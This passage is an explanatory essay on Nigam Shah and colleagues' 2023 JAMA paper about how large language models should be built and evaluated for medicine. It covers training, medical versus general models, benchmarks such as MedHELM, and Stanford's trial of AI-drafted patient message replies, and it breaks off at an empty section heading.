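# Nigam Shah on how large language models should be created and adopted in medicine

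## What did the 2023 JAMA paper argue?

In August 2023, three executives of Stanford Health Care, Stanford University's hospital system in California, published *Creation and Adoption of Large Language Models in Medicine* in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association. Nigam Shah, the first author, was the system's chief data scientist and a professor of medicine and of biomedical data science. David Entwistle was its president and chief executive, and Michael Pfeffer was its chief information officer. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then write, summarise and answer questions. Shah and his co-authors wanted doctors, who had been asking how these models would change medicine, to ask instead how medicine should shape them.

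ChatGPT, released in November 2022, passed 100 million users within two months, and by the time the JAMA paper appeared, hospitals were already trying ready-made models from technology companies. In April 2023 Microsoft (2023) announced that it would build OpenAI's models into the software of Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records (EHRs), the digital files in which hospitals keep a patient's notes, codes, test results and orders. Stanford Health Care was among the first customers. That summer it ran a five-week trial in which a model drafted replies to patients' messages for 162 primary care and gastroenterology clinicians, who could edit each draft before sending it (Stanford Medicine, 2024). Garcia, Ma and colleagues, including Pfeffer, date the trial from 10 July to 13 August. JAMA accepted the paper on the trial's second day and put it online in the trial's last week. Shah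 and his co-authors were therefore warning against relying on off-the-shelf models unexamined while their own hospital was testing one.

### How a language model is made

The argument depends on how companies build LLMs, which Shah and colleagues explain with a toy example. If the entire training text is two questions, "where are we going" and "where are we at", then "going" follows "where are we" in one of the two, so its probability after those words is 0.5.

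An LLM estimates such probabilities using a transformer, a type of neural network dating from 2017, with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It does not keep a table of counts, which would be nearly empty because most long strings of words occur nowhere in any collection of text. During training, a program gives the network a passage up to some point, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a unit of text, about three-quarters of an English word). The program then compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to give that token a higher probability, repeating the process over billions of tokens.

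Language models learn by self-supervision, which means nobody has to label the data because the text already contains the word to be predicted. The same method works on patient records, where a model can learn to predict the next diagnosis or treatment code. By 2023, there were medical models trained on text and others trained on these codes. Models also develop abilities such as summarising without being explicitly trained for them.

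To give a sense of scale, Shah and colleagues cite figures for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model: 45 terabytes of text, roughly 500 billion tokens and a cost of about $4.6 million. They took these from Wikipedia, and the first is misleading, though this doesn't affect their argument. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, gives 45 terabytes as the size of a web crawl before filtering. Filtering reduced the crawl to 570 gigabytes, and GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens from it and other sources.

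A model that only continues text makes a poor assistant. When a user asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, it produced similar requests, such as one to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was predicting a pattern, as if the request were text on a random webpage. On a webpage, such a line may well be part of a list of similar lines.

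Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which is further training on pairs of instructions and desired responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did it. The company hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's outputs for about 33,000. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-3 so that its answers scored well with the second model. The contractors preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what is in the source, tuning cut the rate of invented material from 41% to 21%.

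Details of this work provide some of the best support for the JAMA article. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits a model to the preferences of particular people, mostly the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers. The choice of examples also mattered a good deal. On requests from OpenAI's customers, their model beat a common baseline 73% of the time, while versions of GPT-3 tuned on two public collections of academic language tasks beat the same baseline less than 30% of the time. A hospital's requests differ from those of OpenAI's customers too, so it is reasonable to suspect that general tuning serves hospitals less well than tuning on clinical requests would.

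Shah and colleagues cite OpenAI's shorter announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which further supports their argument. Tuning used less than 2% of the computation and data of the first training stage, and OpenAI thought that it mainly unlocked abilities the model already had. If that is right, medical instructions alone could do little to make up for what a model failed to learn from its original data, so medicine has reason to care about both stages.

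### The argument and its support

Set out step by step, the case runs as follows.

1. General-purpose models, which companies train mainly on public text and do not build for medicine, can perform many medical tasks. But they have not seen medical records in training, and nobody has tuned them specifically for a medical task.
2. People increasingly use these models for medical tasks without verifying the benefits claimed for them.
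3. If the medical profession does not say what it needs, technology companies will decide what is right for medicine.
4. The profession has made this mistake before, by not shaping most of the information technology in health care.
5. The stakes are large: the possible disruption to work such as documentation, coding and communication with patients amounts to 1.8% to 3.2% of health care revenue.
6. The profession must therefore supply relevant training data, specify the benefits it wants, and test for those benefits in real use.

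JAMA published the four-page article as a Special Communication. It has a glossary, one figure and twelve references, and reports no new data. Shah disclosed that he had co-founded Prealize Health, which does predictive analytics, and Atropos Health, which generates evidence on demand. Entwistle and Pfeffer made no disclosures. The article promotes no product, but both types of company could benefit if hospitals analyzed their records more. Its advice that health systems should take more control came from people who ran a health system.

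Shah and colleagues support the second premise with Wornow and colleagues' review of medical language models, and the fifth with a figure from the consultancy McKinsey. They give no citation for the first, third or fourth.

The claim that general-purpose models had not been trained on medical records was plausible in 2023, since hospitals do not post patients' files on the open web, but nobody outside the companies could confirm it. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI disclosed only that it had used publicly available data and data licensed from third parties. It withheld details of how it built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Shah and colleagues themselves want someone to ask vendors whether their models were trained on any medical data, which suggests that they did not know the answer either.

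Even if the claim is true, a model that was never trained on patient records may still be able to use one. A figure in the article shows a user submitting a patient's EHR with an instruction to summarise it. The record then enters the context window, the text that a model can take in at once when it answers. This approach was limited in 2023. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), an overview of OpenAI's models, lists a short context window among the weaknesses that the company admitted in GPT-4. The importance of the first premise therefore depends partly on how well a longer window can substitute for training on records.

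The danger of technology companies deciding on medicine's behalf was real, but they had less control than the article's wording suggests. Someone had to define a good answer for OpenAI, for example, and the company chose the 40 contractors who did. Yet a hospital still chooses which tools to buy, where to use them and whether a clinician must approve the output, as Stanford's message trial required. Some hospitals were also already building models. TechTarget's *Experts*, a news summary of the article, mentions NYUTron, which New York University researchers had trained to predict readmissions and other outcomes, and which was in use across the university's hospitals.

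### Did medicine make this mistake before?

The article's urgency comes largely from its appeal to history. The evidence for that appeal is mixed, though many clinicians who work with EHRs would accept it. *Modernizing a National Electronic Health Record* (Atkins, Clancy and Elnahal, 2023) describes how the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began developing its own record system, VistA, in the 1970s. Clinicians were heavily involved in the design, which is probably why they liked the system, and this supports Shah's argument. But each hospital could also adapt VistA to local needs, and the VA ended up with more than 130 versions, which made it hard to spread improvements or common clinical practices. In 2017 the VA decided to replace VistA with a commercial product.

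The replacement also went badly. After the first sites switched in October 2020, staff dealt with lost consultation requests and incomplete data transfers, and the project's scale prevented further changes in response to front-line experience. The VA halted new installations in early 2023. Atkins and colleagues belong to the organisation whose decisions they describe, and the pandemic complicated the launch, so the case cannot settle which approach is better. It does show that clinicians can be closely involved in developing software, and like the result, while the health system is still left with a serious coordination problem. This is directly relevant to a plan for many hospitals to shape their own models.

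Outside the VA, federal money did much to spread EHRs. According to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, a 2009 law distributed more than $30 billion to hospitals, clinics and physicians that adopted EHRs and met government requirements. More than 95% of hospitals now have one. Certifiers reviewed the products before installation, but the programme's evaluations after installation were never effective. On this account, the profession's silence was only part of the problem. Buyers also had a strong financial reason to install systems quickly, and nobody properly checked how those systems performed in use. This history supports Shah's call for testing in practice more than it supports his call for medicine to design the technology.

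Some research has examined whether involving clinicians helps. *A qualitative study of physician perspectives on adaptation to electronic health records* cites an earlier finding that clinicians are more satisfied with a system's clinical content when they have contributed significantly to it. A later survey, *Physicians’ Complex Relationships With Health Information Technology and Burnout*, concludes that physicians need to be deeply involved in design, including the design of AI for clinical decisions. Both are consistent with the article's premise, but greater satisfaction is weaker evidence than better care would be, and a stated need for involvement is weaker still.

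### The stakes and the conclusion

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, published in June 2023, identified 63 business uses and estimated that they could be worth $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year across all industries if organisations adopted them. The percentages for health care come from the same exercise. They are projections of potential value, which no hospital had realised, though Shah and colleagues present them as a measure of disruption. It is a little awkward for an article about unverified benefits to base its case for urgency on one. Still, the argument depends only on LLMs being able to affect a lot of medical work, which few people in 2023 would have disputed.

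The last step has a larger problem, because a hospital can meet two of the three demands without meeting the third. It could buy a general-purpose model, state the benefit it expects and test for that benefit without training anything. Stanford's trial of drafted messages came close to this. Testing is needed whichever model a hospital uses, but the demand for training data must be supported by separate evidence that learning from records makes a model better at clinical work.

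Shah was bolder on the first point in interviews than in JAMA. He told Stanford Medicine that hospitals should pick a use and then train a model "from the ground up" on patient data stripped of identifying details. Patient records also pose a problem because they capture both good and bad care. In November 2023, he proposed that hospitals choose deliberately what they feed to models and adopt policies of not trusting the output in areas where they know their own care is poor, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Clinical AI tools require the right 'diet'*.

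### Who should do what

Shah and colleagues ask the medical profession as a whole to create shared sets of medical instructions with correct responses, such as a request to summarise a patient's past specialist visits paired with a good summary. They also ask it to define the benefits it expects and carry out evaluations that are more like a road test than a written exam. Shah complained to Stanford Medicine about "LLM bingo", in which people tick off what a model can do, such as pass medical exams or summarise a history, without asking how well it does these things or whether it helps patients, saves time or lowers costs.

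The article suggests that health systems could perhaps train shared, open-source models on their own data instead of paying for GPT-4. This would be more expensive than the vendors' task, which is only to answer two questions: whether their models saw any medical data in training, and whether the type of self-supervision suits the intended use. The article makes no recommendations for regulators, and it does not say who would pay for the shared models, who would hold the data, or what a hospital should do if a vendor declines to answer.

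## Do medical models need to be trained on medical records?

The JAMA paper's demand for training data covers two kinds of medical model, one that processes text and one that processes codes. The case for training on patient records isn't equally strong for both.

### Text models and code models

Like GPT-3, a text-based medical model learns to predict the next word and can summarise, translate and answer questions. It differs from a general-purpose model mainly in its training text, such as progress notes or journal abstracts.

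A code-based model is trained on medical codes instead of text. Hospitals record diagnoses, procedures, drug orders and laboratory tests as standard codes with dates, and a model can learn the patterns in that sequence much as it would learn a language. *Creation and Adoption of Large Language Models in Medicine* gives the example of a model learning when a patient with a code for hypertension is likely to get a code for a stroke, heart attack or kidney failure.

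Shah's group at Stanford had already built such a model, which Steinberg, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models Are An Effective Representation Learning Technique For Electronic Health Record*, describe in detail. They divided each patient's record into days, d₁ to d_N, each holding a set of codes. The model estimates the probability of the whole record by predicting one day at a time:

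p(d₁, …, d_N) = p(d₁) × p(d₂ | d₁) × … × p(d_N | d₁, …, d_{N−1})

At each step, the network uses all the earlier days, the patient's age and the time between visits to estimate the probability that each of 21,664 codes will appear on the next recorded day. To keep the calculation manageable, the model treats the codes within a day as independent given the patient's history. This assumption is probably false, since a diagnosis and its usual test tend to appear together, but Steinberg and colleagues found that it worked well in practice.

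To make these predictions, the network has to compress a patient's history into a fixed-length list of 400 or 800 numbers, called an embedding. After training, the researchers set aside the next-day predictions and fed the embeddings to a much simpler statistical model, which learned from past cases to estimate risks such as readmission within 30 days. A hospital does the expensive training once and can then reuse the embeddings for many different predictions.

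### The evidence available in 2023

Steinberg and colleagues used 3.4 million patient records from Stanford's adult and children's hospitals. They trained on data through 2015 and tested on cases from August 2016 to August 2017. For comparison, they gave similar statistical models a cruder summary of each patient, based on how often each code appeared in the record. The scores below are AUROCs, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

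| Outcome | Code counts | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.834 | 0.852 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.783 | 0.792 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.792 | 0.837 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.809 | 0.814 |
| Abnormal blood sugar test | 0.700 | 0.756 |

The average gain was 3.5%, and predictions of readmission, the usual example of what these models are for, hardly improved. The embeddings helped far more when past cases were scarce, with an average gain of 19% on the smallest training samples (100 cases, ten of which had the outcome). This matters for rare conditions and small hospitals. The model used no clinical notes or test results, and the team did not try it at another hospital.

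This is good evidence that self-supervision extracts more information from a record than counting codes. But both methods learned from the same hospital's records, so the experiment could not show whether a general-purpose model would have done worse.

The JAMA paper's other main source, *The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models* (Wornow, Xu and colleagues, 2023), has a similar gap. The review, which Shah and Pfeffer co-wrote, covered 84 medical models published before March 2023. Fifty were text-based, and the other 34 used patients' timelines, recorded mostly as codes. Nearly all the text-based models had been trained on just two collections. One was PubMed's journal abstracts and articles, and the other was MIMIC-III, about two million notes written between 2001 and 2012 in the intensive care unit of a single Boston hospital. Roughly half of the text-based models had never been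 validated on clinical text.

In 2023, a "medical model" was often one trained on medical journals. The three text models that seemed to perform best had been trained on private hospital records, which is weak evidence that records help, but their developers had not released them for others to check. Wornow and colleagues left general-purpose models out of the review because they "tend to underperform" on specialist tasks. They cited two papers for this, one of which had tested GPT-3, which was already old by then. So neither of the JAMA paper's sources directly compared a model trained on records with a strong general-purpose one.

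### Shah's remedies

One of the paper's remedies was a shared set of medical instructions with correct responses. Shah's group released an early version, MedAlign, later in August 2023. Fifteen clinicians wrote 983 instructions they would want to give a model with access to a patient's record, and reference answers for 303 of them. Clinicians then judged the answers of six general-purpose models and found errors in 35% of GPT-4's, the lowest rate of the six. MedAlign has been more useful as a test than as training material. Its 303 answers from one health system would do little to tune a model, since OpenAI's contractors had written answers to about 13,000 prompts to tune GPT-3.

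The other remedy was for health systems to train open models on their own data. Shah later softened his position on this. In 2023 he wanted hospitals to train models from scratch on patient data, and he asked Stanford Medicine's interviewer whether anyone would want medical advice based on "what's floating around Reddit". In May 2024, on the podcast NEJM AI Grand Rounds (2024), he suggested training first on textbooks and edited reference works and then tuning on records, the order in which a medical student learns. He also conceded that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether GPT-4 had been trained on patient records.

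One of the podcast's hosts objected that medical records exist mainly to support billing and sometimes only loosely reflect the patient's condition. Shah answered that this would make them ideal for training a billing model. For a model meant to practise medicine, he would use only good records: "Care as it should be, not care as it is." This extends his earlier remark about controlling a model's diet. His answer is reasonable, but someone would have to decide which care was good across millions of records, and Shah did not explain how.

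He imagined ten health systems and five medical publishers pooling their material and putting the resulting model in the public domain. Hospitals have rarely shared data like this, but he thought they might if each got a useful model in return. Patients would also have to be willing to share anonymous data, according to HealthLeaders' *Clinical AI tools must be fed the right data* (2023).

Research by Shah's group also suggests that hospitals can start from someone else's model, though they may need their own records to train it further. *Nigam Shah*, his profile at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, summarises a study in which continuing to train an existing code-based model on another hospital's data was 60% to 90% more sample-efficient than training a local model from scratch.

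### Would it save money?

The JAMA paper gives cost as a reason to train shared models, but it overstates GPT-4's price per word tenfold. It lists the price as $0.06 to $0.12 per 1,000 tokens and equates 1,000 tokens to "about 75 words", when by its own definition of a token they are about 750 words.

At the correct rate, a long patient record of 100,000 tokens, or 75,000 words, would cost $6 to $12 to process. The paper's conversion would turn the same record into a million tokens and raise the cost to $60 to $120. When the paper appeared, GPT-4 could not process a record that long at once, so a hospital would have had to split it up. The worry about cost was fair, because even $6 per record is a lot if clinicians query thousands of records a day.

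The paper's evidence that a small model could do the job more cheaply is weaker. It cites Alpaca, a Stanford model that reportedly matched OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with 4% as many parameters and cost $600 to create. But the $600 covered only the tuning, and Meta had already paid much more to train the underlying model, LLaMA. Alpaca's developers tuned it on 52,000 examples generated by text-davinci-003, and the claim of equal performance came from a small blind comparison that they judged themselves. In May 2023, before the JAMA paper appeared, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley found that models tuned to imitate a stronger one pick up its style much better than its factual accuracy, which is a serious drawback in medicine.

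Alpaca also had no medical training. The JAMA paper uses it to suggest that small models trained on relevant data could compete with large ones, but Alpaca showed only that a small general-purpose model could cheaply copy some of a large one's behaviour.

### Medical models against their own base models

The fairest way to test whether medical training helps is to compare a general-purpose model with a copy of it trained further on medical material. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for ten medical language models. The team came from Carnegie Mellon, Johns Hopkins, the medical software company Abridge, and Mistral AI, which makes general-purpose models. They first released results in 2024.

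Small changes in a prompt's wording can alter a model's score, and developers tend to choose wording that suits their own model. Jeong and colleagues therefore searched up to 110 combinations of prompt format and worked examples separately for each model. They counted a win only if the difference was statistically significant. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models beat their base models in 26.7% of comparisons, tied in 16.7% and did worse in 56.7%.

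Those percentages come from only 30 comparisons (ten models on three tasks) because full-length notes would not fit in the prompt alongside the worked examples. The three tasks used short extracts, for instance to work out what an abbreviation meant. Without worked examples, the researchers could include five more tasks, and the result was less lopsided, with 28% wins, 36% ties and 36% losses.

In that second test, Clinical-Camel won on 87.5% of the tasks and Med42-v1 on 75%, and neither lost on any. Both started from a version of Llama 2 without instruction tuning and trained partly on medical questions or other material in conversational form. They may well have improved because they learned to follow instructions, which would support Shah's call for instruction datasets more than his call for records.

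None of the ten models is known to have been trained on hospital records. Eight were trained on journal articles, guidelines, exam questions and similar material, and the developer of the other two has not disclosed its data. The study is strong evidence against a common way of making medical models in 2023 and 2024, but it provides much less evidence about the method Shah proposed.

More recent comparisons have found more benefit from medical training. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS continued training three models on 7.3 million medical documents from the German-language web. On German medical questions, the two models with about 7 billion parameters gained roughly six percentage points each, and the third, with 24 billion, gained 1.6 points. Without the extra training,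 the larger model still scored about seven points higher than the better of the two small models did with it. Extra medical text seems to help most where a model is small or has seen little of the relevant language, and hospitals that must keep data on their own computers may have to use small models.

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), from the medical AI company Sophont, the research group MedARC and the AI company Prime Intellect, is the broadest recent comparison. It tested 61 models on up to 30 medical benchmarks and scored each by how often it beat the others. Google's MedGemma 27B scored 0.502, against 0.461 for its base model, and the smaller MedGemma models improved by a similar amount. Baichuan-M3, a large Chinese medical model, scored marginally below its base model on questions with checkable answers (0.598 against 0.603) but clearly above it on open-ended ones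 (0.568 against 0.516).

Warner and colleagues conclude that medical training is useful, and it appears to be for these models. But general-purpose models took the top seven places on the checkable questions and the top two on the open-ended ones. The study also compared finished products, so it cannot separate the effect of patient records from that of better questions, better tuning or anything else the developers added.

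NYU Langone, the hospital system that built NYUTron, came closer to testing Shah's proposal with Lang1 in 2025. It trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on a mixture of its own clinical notes and web text, then tested them on hospital tasks such as predicting readmissions and denied insurance claims. Before training on these tasks, neither Lang1 nor general-purpose models did well on most of them. After such training, a 1-billion-parameter version of Lang1 beat general-purpose models many times its size. The hospital built both the model and the test, and the tasks are predictions about its own operations, where local records ought to help most. Still, this is the best evidence for the JAMA paper's claim about text models.

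For code-based models, however, recent evidence suggests that training on medical records may not be necessary. In 2023 Shah's group released a version of Steinberg's model with a benchmark called EHRSHOT, built from the timelines of about 7,000 Stanford patients, according to slides from Stanford University (2023). Researchers have since translated the codes into ordinary descriptions and given these to general-purpose models that turn text into embeddings. *LLM Embeddings Match EHR Foundation Models* reports that the general-purpose embeddings could match the specialised model on EHRSHOT, the benchmark released with it. They did slightly better on patients from elsewhere, whose records included codes missing from the specialised model's fixed vocabulary. The specialised model was still much faster, processing the benchmark in minutes, while one general-purpose model needed many hours on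 the same computers.

These results suggest that training on records can make small, cheap models good at particular hospital tasks, but they do not show that a model must train on records to be useful with them. Stanford's later tool, ChatEHR, puts the patient's record in the context window of general-purpose models.

### Clinical products against general chatbots

Comparisons of clinical products with chatbots often come up in this debate, but they mostly test something else. For *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a team led from the University of California, San Francisco, had 149 American physicians compare answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. The answers came from OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for clinicians, and from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The physicians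 did not know which system had written each answer.

The graders preferred OpenEvidence on all five measures. Its wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points on accuracy and by 39 on the quality of sources. OpenEvidence supplied the questions, which came from its own users, and sent out the surveys. Just over half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts. Those without accounts also preferred it, but by a smaller margin.

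The result shows that a product built for doctors can serve them better than a general chatbot. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to engineering and customisation. The study did not isolate any effect of training on patient records, and its questions were about medical knowledge, which a system can find in the literature without having seen patient records.

### Simulating a patient's future

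Code-based models can also generate records. A model that has learned which codes tend to follow which can extend a patient's timeline one event at a time, as a chatbot extends a sentence. Some researchers describe these models as "zero-shot" predictors, meaning they can forecast an outcome without training for that specific task, and talk of a coming "MedGPT moment". Shah has been sceptical. He and two colleagues responded in a Nature Medicine commentary, *How to interpret ‘zero-shot’ results from generative EHR models* (Bedi, Fries and Shah, 2026), and summarised their case in *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (Stanford HAI, 2026).

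Suppose a doctor wants to know a patient's risk of readmission within 30 days. The model generates 100 possible futures, a readmission code appears in 60 of them, and the software reports a risk of 60%. That figure measures only how often readmission happens in the model's simulations. If the model produces readmission codes too often, the true rate for such patients could be 35%. Running 10,000 simulations would estimate the model's rate more precisely but would not correct the error. A hospital that relied on the number could overtreat low-risk patients or, if the model underestimated risk, miss high-risk ones.

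Bedi and colleagues place these models roughly where language models were between GPT-2 and GPT-3, before the increase in scale and the human feedback that produced ChatGPT. They ask developers to report five things:

- how well the model performs on rare events as well as common ones;
- whether its risks are calibrated, so that about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk go on to have the outcome;
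- how often it fails to generate a complete timeline;
- whether it relies on administrative shortcuts, such as discharge codes, when it should be using medical conditions;
- how it performs, without retraining, on a fundamentally different group of patients.

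## How should the benefits of a medical model be verified?

In 2023, people who thought language models could practise medicine often pointed out that the models had passed the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Shah and his co-authors responded with a comparison to driving. A learner takes a multiple-choice test on the rules of the road, while manufacturers and regulators separately make sure that the car is safe. The learner then takes a road test in a safe car and gets a licence. According to TechTarget's account of the argument, citing a medical exam as proof that a model can give medical advice is like giving the multiple-choice test to the car.

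A written exam works for doctors because it is one check among several. Candidates for a licence have spent years seeing patients under supervision, so examiners can assume a lot about them that they cannot assume about a model. Exam questions may also have been in a model's training text, in which case a high score partly reflects memory.

It is less clear whether the model should be compared to the car or the driver, and Shah's colleagues at Stanford have done both. In a later review, they likened exam-style testing to assessing a car with multiple-choice questions. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025) compares it to judging a person's driving from a written test alone. The difference matters because a car only has to be safe in competent hands, while a driver has to make decisions. A model is more like a car when it drafts text for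 a doctor and more like a driver when it prescribes by itself.

A car also does one job and changes little after its sale, whereas a hospital may use the same model for dozens of tasks and developers replace models within months. A single test of a model therefore covers little and soon goes out of date. The user's skill matters too. Discussing an Oxford study of medical chatbots, a specialist said in VentureBeat's *Just add humans* that patients leave things out because they don't know what is relevant. In her own car analogy, the driver, the roads and the weather all affect whether a journey is safe.

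### What counts as a valid claim

*Creation and Adoption of Large Language Models in Medicine* calls for testing benefits in real use. Such a test requires a specific claim that names a task, a workflow, a metric and an outcome chosen beforehand. In the "LLM bingo" that Shah complained about, people name only the task.

Suppose a clinic hears that AI saves doctors time on patients' messages. It could turn that into a testable claim as follows:

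- **Task:** draft replies to non-urgent questions about medicines.
- **Workflow:** the draft appears in the EHR inbox, and a clinician edits or discards it before replying.
- **Metric:** the number of seconds between opening a message and sending the reply, taken from the EHR's log.
- **Prespecified outcome:** over eight weeks, clinicians with drafts spend at least 30 seconds less per reply, on average, than colleagues randomly assigned to work without them.

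Choosing the outcome in advance prevents the clinic from measuring many outcomes and reporting only the one that improved. The clinic would also need to check a sample of replies for errors, since faster replies are no benefit if they are wrong more often. A good result would support using this model for this task, but it would not show how well the model summarises records.

### What researchers were testing

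Shah's group next examined how far published research fell short of this. In *A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications*, which JAMA published online in October 2024, Bedi, Liu and colleagues classified 519 studies from January 2022 to February 2024. Only 5% of the studies used data from real patient care, while 44.5% tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing exam questions. Accuracy was measured in 95.4% of the studies, but only 4.6% considered practical matters of deployment. Four studies looked at writing clinical notes and one at assigning billing codes, although hospitals would most like to hand over laborious work of this kind.

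The reviewers and GPT-4 classified most studies from their titles and abstracts, so they may have missed some uses of patient data. They would have to have missed very many to change the overall finding.

The group then built a broader test, MedHELM, which it announced in February 2025 and published in Nature Medicine as *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026). The researchers drafted a list of 98 tasks and showed it to 29 clinicians from 14 specialties, who rated its coverage 4.21 out of 5 and made 107 comments. The researchers used the comments to expand the list to 121 tasks in five categories. They assembled 37 benchmarks, including 12 new ones based on health records, and kept 14 datasets private, partly so that developers could not train on them.

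When a question has a fixed answer, a program checks whether the model's answer matches. For free text, such as a clinical note, a jury of three language models rates each answer for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The researchers tested nine models, and newer models have since overtaken all of them.

| Category | Example of a task | Range of scores (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | Sorting patients' messages | 0.76–0.89 |
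| Clinical note generation | Writing a progress note | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | Listing possible diagnoses | 0.63–0.77 |
| Medical research assistance | Analysing trial data | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | Generating billing codes | 0.53–0.63 |

DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini did best overall on MedHELM, each winning 66% of its head-to-head comparisons. General benchmarks predicted these results poorly. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, was in the 86th percentile on general rankings but the 44th on MedHELM.

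The differences between categories are harder to interpret. The jury scored all six note-writing benchmarks, whereas the five administrative ones used exact matching or a similar measure. Unlike exact matching, the jury gives partial credit, so some of the models' apparent weakness at administrative tasks may come from the scoring.

The evidence for the jury is also thin. Its ratings agreed with clinicians' slightly better than clinicians agreed with one another (0.47 against 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the comparison covered only 56 answers. The preprint by Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) gives the jury's figure a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.69. On clinical notes alone, the jury agreed with clinicians less than they agreed with one another (0.31 against 0.46).

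MedHELM is a clear improvement over exam questions, because it covers work that hospitals do and some of its benchmarks use real records. But 37 benchmarks can't test 121 tasks thoroughly, and 15 of the 22 subcategories have only one benchmark each.

### Has the evidence caught up?

Research has grown greatly since the JAMA paper, but the share that tests models in use has changed little. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) analysed 11,628 PubMed records from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 2.5% described a randomised, controlled or prospective study, and 84 were randomised trials. Over the period, the average age at publication of the newest model named in a study rose from about four months to about eighteen.

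Randomised trials tended to test especially old models. Of those that named a model, 62% had tested a family that its developer no longer updates, and half did not specify the version. Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model more than the slowness of trials, because trials of families still in development were no further behind than other studies. That inference is shaky, because only 22 trials tested such families, and a slow trial may have started with a current model that the developer abandoned before the results came out. Their suggestion that trials treat the model as a replaceable part is sensible either way.

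Benchmarks also have gaps. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues at Apple used GPT-5.2 to classify 18,707 questions from six public benchmarks of health advice for consumers. Managing chronic disease accounted for 5.5% of the questions, though chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to American doctors' offices. Text copied from medical records appeared in 0.6%, and self-harm or suicidal thoughts in less than 0.7%. People may ask a chatbot different things from what they ask a doctor, so office visits are an imperfect comparison. The audit also did not test whether models do worse on the neglected topics. But because so few questions include text from medical records, a high average score on these benchmarks is little evidence of how well a model would answer a patient who pastes in a discharge summary.

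Adding the missing questions would improve a written test, but it still would not show whether clinicians use a model's answers, notice its mistakes or spend more time checking its work than it saves them. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, an August 2026 article, therefore requires separate tests of a model's output and of its use within a clinical workflow. Stanford similarly found that benchmarks were insufficient for monitoring its own tool, ChatEHR.

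### Drafted replies at Stanford

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 Stanford trial that was an early test of drafted messages in practice. GPT-3.5 sorted each incoming message into one of four types, such as medications or test results. GPT-4 then drafted a reply using the message, some details from the record and the last clinic note. The clinician could start from the draft or from a blank reply. The researchers compared the five weeks of the trial with an earlier five-week period.

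On average, clinicians used 20% of the drafts available to them. Pharmacists in primary care used 44%, and primary care nurses 11%. Average time per reply rose by 12 seconds, from about 260, though a change that small could easily be due to chance.

These figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 6 seconds saved to 29 seconds lost per reply, which rules out a large saving across the inbox. They are less informative about the drafts that clinicians used. Only about 11% of all replies began with a draft, so saving a full minute on each of those would have made the average reply just six or seven seconds faster. Clinicians' times also varied so much that the imaginary clinic above would need roughly 190 clinicians in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 30-second saving.

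Clinicians' average self-reported mental workload nevertheless fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and their work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale of 0 to 4. This is encouraging, but only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, and there was no comparison group without drafts. It is also a little odd that the burden fell so much when most people ignored the tools most of the time. A draft may help someone who reads it and then writes their own reply, or the clinicians may have responded to the novelty and attention.

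The trial had a defined task, a real workflow and good metrics. However, its primary outcome was how often clinicians used the drafts, which is not itself a benefit, and the trial did not measure whether patients were better off.

Later work has mostly agreed with it. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* is a study of 122 physicians at the University of California, San Diego. With drafts, the physicians spent longer reading messages and sent longer replies, but their reply time did not change. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts and reports low uptake and inconsistent time savings in live pilots. In simulations, however, raters often judged the drafts to be at least as good as clinicians' own replies. Researchers could have measured the drafts' quality with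 a benchmark, but they needed a trial to learn that clinicians would leave most of them unused.

### Do clinicians do better with a model?

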